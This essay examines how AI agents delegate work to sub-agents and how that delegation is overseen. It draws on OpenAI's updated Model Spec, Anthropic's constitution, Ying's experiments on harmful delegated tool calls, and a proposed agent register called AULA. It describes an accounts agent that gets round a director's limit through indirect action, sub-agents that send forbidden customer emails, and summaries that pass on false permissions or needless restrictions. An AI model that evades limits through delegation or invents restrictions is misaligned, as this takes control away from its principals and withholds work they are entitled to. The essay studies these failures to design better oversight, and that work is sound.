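OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found a new note that models should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This goes somewhat further than a ban on giving forbidden orders. It would also cover an accounts agent that got round the director's limit by switching on automatic reminders to customers, without ordering a sub-agent to do anything.

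Under the new Spec, a model should also support correction and shutdown, and flag evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, which is close to a duty to report. It should "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even in what looks like a test. However, users can now override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which they previously could not.

Under Anthropic's constitution, a business that builds on Claude can give its users more freedom, but never more than it has itself. Claude relates to the agents it directs as a business or user relates to Claude, so the same limit should apply to them. If another agent without the power to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. This rule would catch some of the false permissions in Chu's summaries. Claude should also be more wary of instructions that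 loosen its limits than of ones that tighten them. That is sensible, though Chu's false restrictions suggest that too much caution also has a small drawback, since it leads to needless requests.

These documents describe what the companies want, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match. In Ying's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no harmful tool calls when acting as a subordinate with tools, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made them in 65% of tasks. The result is consistent with such rules affecting behaviour, but it cannot show which part of Anthropic's training was responsible.

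### Recording who authorised each sub-agent

Most of these steps leave no record unless someone designs one. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or where its authority came from. They propose a register of agents and sub-agents as part of a larger system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each entry would include machine-readable legal terms, which software would evaluate whenever the agent tried to act.

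The sub-agent's entry would list the wholesaler, the accounts agent that created the sub-agent, the ban on contacting customers, and an expiry time. The mail system could then refuse the sub-agent's emails to customers, and a customer who received one anyway could find out whom to complain to.

AULA is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing and who would run the register among the open questions, and they accept that some agents will remain outside it. Someone must also translate "do not contact customers" into terms that software can evaluate, a difficulty that technical limits share. A public register would matter most when agents from different companies deal with one another. Inside the wholesaler, an ordinary log would do nearly as well if it recorded each brief word for word, what access was granted and on whose authority, and when the sub-agent stopped.

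It is less clear that records change how agents behave. Ying and colleagues tested a defence based on tracing accountability. It cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65% to 6%, but the share of tasks that GPT-5's subordinates carried out in full rose from 37% to 53%. A company should therefore test such a measure on the models it uses.

### Which of a commander's tasks carry over

| Commander's task | For an orchestrating agent |
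|---|---|
| Teach the rules | Carries over, but every new sub-agent needs the whole brief, because it does not remember the last one |
| Check that subordinates understood | Carries over as a back-brief or a trial run |
| Set up reporting | Carries over, with a route to a person |
| Supervise | Carries over and is partly easier, because software can record every action |
| Stop a breach | Carries over, within the authority the principal gave |
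| Secure the evidence | Carries over, and software can do it automatically |
| Start disciplinary or penal action | Does not carry over |
| Keep up discipline and morale, and set an example | Mostly does not carry over |

Punishing one sub-agent doesn't change how the next one behaves, so a fault that appears in 2% of runs will keep appearing in about 2% of runs until somebody changes the brief, the access or the model. After a breach, the company should therefore find out how often the fault occurs. An army might treat one stolen watch as one soldier's lapse, but the company has to assume that any sub-agent running on the same model with the same brief might have done the same.

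Of a commander's tasks, rehearsal carries over best to an AI agent. A captain can walk her guards through an escape once or twice before dark, but the accounts agent could run its sub-agent a hundred times on a copy of last year's ledger, with a fake mail system attached, before it touched a real bill. A hundred runs without a forbidden email would not prove the brief safe. But the sub-agent would probably send one in fewer than 3% of runs, because at a 3% rate all hundred runs would be clean only about one time in twenty.
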